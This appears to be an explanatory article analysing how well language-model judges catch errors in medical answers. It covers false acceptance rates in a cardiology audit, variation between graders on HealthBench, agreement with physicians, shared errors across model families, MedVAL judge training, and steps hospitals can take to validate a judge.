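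### Why 3.2% is not a false acceptance rate

To look for errors that GPT-4.1-mini had missed, the internist reviewed 100 claims the model had marked as supported, without seeing any model's verdict. Five were wrong, but the sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

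The 3.2% is a share of the accepted claims, whereas the false acceptance rate is a share of the wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts A claims, of which a share a are wrong, and rejects R claims, of which a share b are wrong. Then:

false acceptance rate = A·a / (A·a + R·b)

In the audit, the judge accepted 14,274 claims, of which about 452 (3.2%) were wrong by the paper's estimate. It correctly refuted another 284 wrong claims. Its false acceptance rate was therefore about 61% (452 of 736 wrong claims), or between 25% and 77% given the confidence interval for the 3.2%. Its false rejection rate was about 2%.

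The two figures differ so much because GPT-5.4 made few mistakes to begin with. About 5% of its claims were wrong before the check, and 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong after it. The 452 accepted errors would amount to about one for every four answers, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold reduction.

The 61% is a rough estimate because it depends on one expert and five wrong claims. The internist judged whether accepted claims were clinically correct, while the auditors compared refuted claims with the guideline text, so the two error counts use slightly different standards. The true rate could be higher, because the system also left "unverifiable" claims unchanged and the sample included none of them. But all five errors were fairly small, and two were the same mistake, a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

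### What the recall figure measures

The paper also reports that a single run caught only 36% to 41% of the real errors. The estimate above implies that the judge caught 39%, but the match is a coincidence and does not confirm the estimate.

The single-run figure is a share of the 59 distinct errors that the auditors confirmed, all of which the judge had flagged in at least one run. Errors the judge never flagged are missing from the total, which makes its recall look too high. But GPT-5.4 also wrote a new answer for each run. If GPT-5.4 made a mistake in the first answer but not in the second, the second run counts as a miss even though that mistake wasn't there to catch, which makes recall look too low.

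Masimov and colleagues recommend running the system three times, because the three runs together caught 71% to 80% of the 59 errors. Some of the additional errors caught may have been in answers the user would never have seen. A better test would have the judge check the same answer three times.

### A second opinion from the model that wrote the answers

GPT-5.4 also judged the 606 refuted claims and 300 of the accepted ones, using the same instructions and guideline passages as GPT-4.1-mini. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.505, which is moderate agreement.

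Refuted claims made up a much higher share of this sample than of the full set, where GPT-4.1-mini refuted only about 4% of the claims it accepted or refuted. If the two models disagreed at the same rates across all those claims, their raw agreement would be about 95% and their kappa about 0.48. Despite the high raw agreement, they would disagree on about two thirds of the claims that at least one of them refuted.

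The paper calls GPT-5.4 an independent judge because it is a different model from the verifier. But GPT-5.4 had written the answers, so its verdicts were a form of self-verification, and the paper acknowledges that it may have the same blind spots when judging as when answering. GPT-5.4 refuted 82% of the real errors that GPT-4.1-mini had caught, which suggests that a model can reject many of its own mistakes when it has the relevant guideline text. However, these errors were probably easier to detect than average, because another model had already caught them.

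### How the grader changes the score

A judge's leniency can change a model's score more than a typical improvement to the model does. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) measured this on HealthBench, the rubric-graded health conversations that Plesner and colleagues used for training. OpenAI had published scores for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, graded by GPT-4.1. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran the same model at the same low reasoning setting and graded its answers with two open-weight models.

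| Grader | All conversations | Hard conversations | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

The score Gemma gave was 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1's overall and 11.6 points higher on the hard conversations, but 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria, a set of 34 general requirements. Gemma was more lenient about requirements specific to one conversation and stricter about general ones, so no single adjustment can convert one grader's scores into the other's.

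GPT-4.1 graded answers from OpenAI's own run, which differed from the ones Gemma graded. That probably doesn't explain the gap, because Gemma gave the low-reasoning answers a higher overall score than GPT-4.1 gave even the answers written with the most reasoning (57.6%). Gemma and Qwen are easier to compare because they graded the same answers, and their scores differed by 9.4 points overall and 15.8 points on the hard conversations.

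Gemma still agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. On 29,511 judgments about whether an answer met a consensus criterion, its F1 score against physicians' labels was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians scored against one another. But physicians agreed only modestly, so this isn't a demanding standard. The test also covered only the consensus criteria, so it provides no evidence about the conversation-specific criteria, on which Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1.

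The choice of judge can even reverse a comparison between two models. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues gave a small European model, EuroLLM-9B, extra medical training, then had three judges compare the retrained model's answers on clinical cases with the original's. With ties counted as half a win, the retrained model won 34% of comparisons according to Qwen3.8-27B, 51% according to Gemma-4-31B and 71% according to Muse-Glimmer-30B.

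Graders can also favor longer answers. A Gemma 3 model trained by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues beat Google's medical model MedGemma by 1.4 points on HealthBench, but trailed it by 2.2 points after a standard adjustment for answer length. They recommend comparing models only under the same grader. This removes differences in overall strictness, but a grader that prefers longer answers would still favor the model that writes more.

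### Agreement with physicians across studies

The widest survey of such judges, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. It compares results from the studies that reported one of three common measures of agreement with human experts.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that agree | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
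| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Agreement was generally higher on narrow tasks with explicit criteria, such as checking facts in a hospital summary, than on subjective ones, such as rating a counselling response. Most of the judges were older models. OpenAI's models appeared in 90 of the 134 studies, most often GPT-4o.

These figures depend heavily on how each study defined agreement. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In another, 80% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59 because one rating was much more common than the others. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked unaltered medical concepts but only 0.24 on altered ones, far below the range in the table. The table seems to include only one main result per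 study, so it may make judges look more consistent than they are.

The medians also can't show which kind of error a judge makes. In the cardiology audit, GPT-4.1-mini accepted an estimated 61% of the wrong claims, yet its verdicts would have matched the human labels on about 95% of all claims because most claims were right.

More capable models don't always agree with clinicians more often. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested six judges on 576 pairs of answers on which all the reviewing clinicians agreed. Gemma-4-31B matched the clinicians' verdict on 76% of pairs, while GPT-5.6 Sol matched it on 66%, slightly less than any other judge. None of the judges used extended reasoning, which might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Unanimous pairs are also probably easier than typical ones, so agreement in ordinary use may be lower. On safety alone, Gemma's kappa with clinicians was only 0.31, but the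 clinicians' kappa with one another was no higher.

### Errors that different models share

Choosing a judge from another company helps less if its errors overlap with the generator's. Li and colleagues warn that models from the same family may have the same gaps in their training, so a GPT judge could give high scores to GPT answers whose errors neither model can recognise. Their review draws this explanation from earlier work and does not measure how often it happens.

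In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model favours models from its own family. They used GPT-5.4-mini to grade five models, including GPT-5.4, on whether their answers to low-risk health questions left out important information, and compared its scores with human scores for 230 answers. On a five-point scale, the judge was 0.04 points too generous to GPT-5.4 on the main measure of lost information and 0.17 points too generous to the other models. On practical next steps, it was 0.08 points too generous to GPT-5.4 and accurate on average for the others.

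These differences are tiny and don't consistently favour GPT-5.4. But only 27 of the 230 answers came from GPT-5.4, so the check could have missed a moderate bias. It also couldn't test whether the judge overlooked factual errors made by models in its own family. Xu and colleagues left it to two medically trained reviewers to check factual accuracy, and they found no errors in the sample.

*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) provides some evidence that models from different companies make the same errors. The study gave five models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same 100 multiple-choice questions in English and Turkish. The models made only 23 errors in 1,000 answers. Five questions produced more than one error, and on each of these, every wrong answer was the same option.

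Two of those questions produced five errors each. A model could be wrong at most twice on a question, once in each language, so at least three of the five models must have made the same mistake. The other three questions produced only two errors each, which could have come from one model answering wrongly in both languages. The study therefore provides clear evidence of errors shared between companies on only two questions.

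One of the two questions asked for the smallest human chromosome. The wrong answers all named chromosome 22, as older teaching did, although chromosome 21 is smaller. The other asked for the chance that a woman carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, given that she has three unaffected sons. In both cases, one wrong option may have been more tempting than the others, so the models could have made the same mistake without learning it from the same text. Whatever the cause, a judge that makes the same mistake will accept the wrong answer.

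Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in their larger study of general multiple-choice questions, though a judge that sees a proposed answer may do better than one that has to choose its own.

The cardiology audit gives a more direct estimate of how much two judges' errors overlap. The internist found five errors that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, and GPT-5.4 refuted three of them. That share overstates GPT-5.4's effectiveness, because the internist reviewed every claim GPT-5.4 disputed but fewer than a third of the others. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate to about a third of the errors GPT-4.1-mini accepted.

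GPT-5.4 missed an estimated 68% of the errors that GPT-4.1-mini missed, but only 18% of those that GPT-4.1-mini caught. If the two models had missed errors independently, these rates would have been similar, and about 30% of all wrong claims would have got past both models, rather than about 42%. The overlap could come from similar training, but both models also read the same five passages, and neither could easily refute a claim if the search had failed to find the relevant text. These estimates rest on very few errors.

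### Training a better judge

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents MedVAL, a method meant to improve judges without physician-labeled training examples. GPT-4o writes a sound medical text and a second version with errors of a chosen severity. It then rates the errors in both versions, and MedVAL keeps the pair for training only if the ratings are close to what MedVAL requested.

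Severity runs from 0 (no risk) to 1 (high risk) in four steps. If d is the requested severity, c the rating of the sound version and e the rating of the altered one, then:

consistency = 1 − [c² + (e − d)² + (e − c − d)²] / 6

MedVAL keeps pairs that score at least 0.9. If GPT-4o rates the sound version correctly and misjudges the altered one by one step, the score is about 0.96 and the pair is kept. A two-step mistake gives about 0.85, so the pair is discarded. The filter removes large inconsistencies but not errors that GPT-4o consistently misses.

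To test the trained judges, 12 physicians rated 840 texts written by language models, including radiology summaries, translations and answers to questions about medication. Training raised the five judges' average F1 score against the physicians' four-level ratings from 36.7% to 51.0%. For the simpler decision of whether a text was safe to use, it raised the average from 66.2% to 82.8%.

Much of the second gain came from one very weak model, Llama-3.2-3B, which rose from 15.3% to 80.9%. Without it, the average rose only from about 79% to 83%. The table shows error rates before and after training, calculated from the published results for the safe-or-unsafe decision.

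| Judge | Unsafe texts accepted | Safe texts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.4% → 8.1% | 4.0% → 44.0% | 52.3% → 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.0% → 21.2% | 34.9% → 21.4% | 66.1% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% → 16.1% | 35.7% → 24.8% | 75.1% → 79.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 21.6% → 15.2% | 19.3% → 16.9% | 79.6% → 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% → 20.8% | 13.9% → 9.4% | 84.8% → 84.9% |

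Training clearly helped the smaller models, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that a hospital can run itself came fairly close to GPT-4o. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy barely changed, but after training it accepted more unsafe texts and rejected fewer safe ones. That could make it a worse judge when text is released without review.

After training, GPT-4o's F1 score on the four-level ratings rose from 54.5% to 58.7%. Aali and colleagues found that the trained model performed no worse than a single physician, within a margin of five points, on 90 texts that several physicians had rated.

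These results may not carry over to a judge that assesses medical answers without a source text. Most of the tasks supplied one, such as a radiology report, and the judge checked whether the output was faithful to it. The researchers also instructed the models to introduce errors into many of the test texts, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The medication questions came closest to ordinary verification because the judge saw only a question and an answer. GPT-4o's F1 score on the four-level ratings for these questions rose from 59.8% to 69.5%, an encouraging result based on 135 examples.

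### How to validate a judge

Together, these studies suggest a practical way to test a judge before relying on it. A hospital should start with answers from the generator it plans to use, covering the kinds of questions its patients or staff will ask. It can run the judge on real cases without showing anyone the verdicts, which Li and colleagues call silent mode. This exposes the judge to natural errors without letting its mistakes affect care.

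Clinicians should next review a mixed sample of accepted and rejected answers, with the judges' verdicts hidden. Reviewing only rejected answers can reveal false alarms but not errors the judges accepted. At least two clinicians should assess each answer, because the cardiology audit relied on one expert and so couldn't measure how often another would have disagreed.

The sample of accepted answers may need to be large. In the cardiology audit, reviewing 100 accepted claims narrowed the estimated false acceptance rate only to between 25% and 77%. If about 3% of accepted answers are wrong, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes a random sample of roughly 1,200. Clinicians can find errors faster by focusing on answers that a second judge disputes. In the audit, 27% of disputed claims were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. The hospital then needs to weight the results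 to reflect how common disputed answers are, as Masimov and colleagues did.

From the two samples, the hospital can calculate the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately, using the formula above. A single agreement, kappa or F1 score isn't enough, because it can stay the same while a judge starts to accept more dangerous answers, as GPT-4o did after MedVAL training. If the judge will compare several generators, the hospital also needs separate rates for each, since a judge that is more lenient towards one model will distort the ranking.

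The judge should preferably come from a different model family than the generator, but the hospital still has to measure how many of the generator's errors the judge catches. If two judges check each answer, the important figure is the share of errors that both accept. Multiplying their separate false acceptance rates would underestimate that share if the judges tend to miss the same errors.

The hospital should then keep the judge's version, instructions, settings and any guidelines it consults unchanged. If the hospital keeps the clinician-labelled answers, it can repeat the test whenever one of these changes. Clinicians will also have to update the labels when medical advice changes. Otherwise, a judge that correctly follows a new guideline will appear to have become less accurate.
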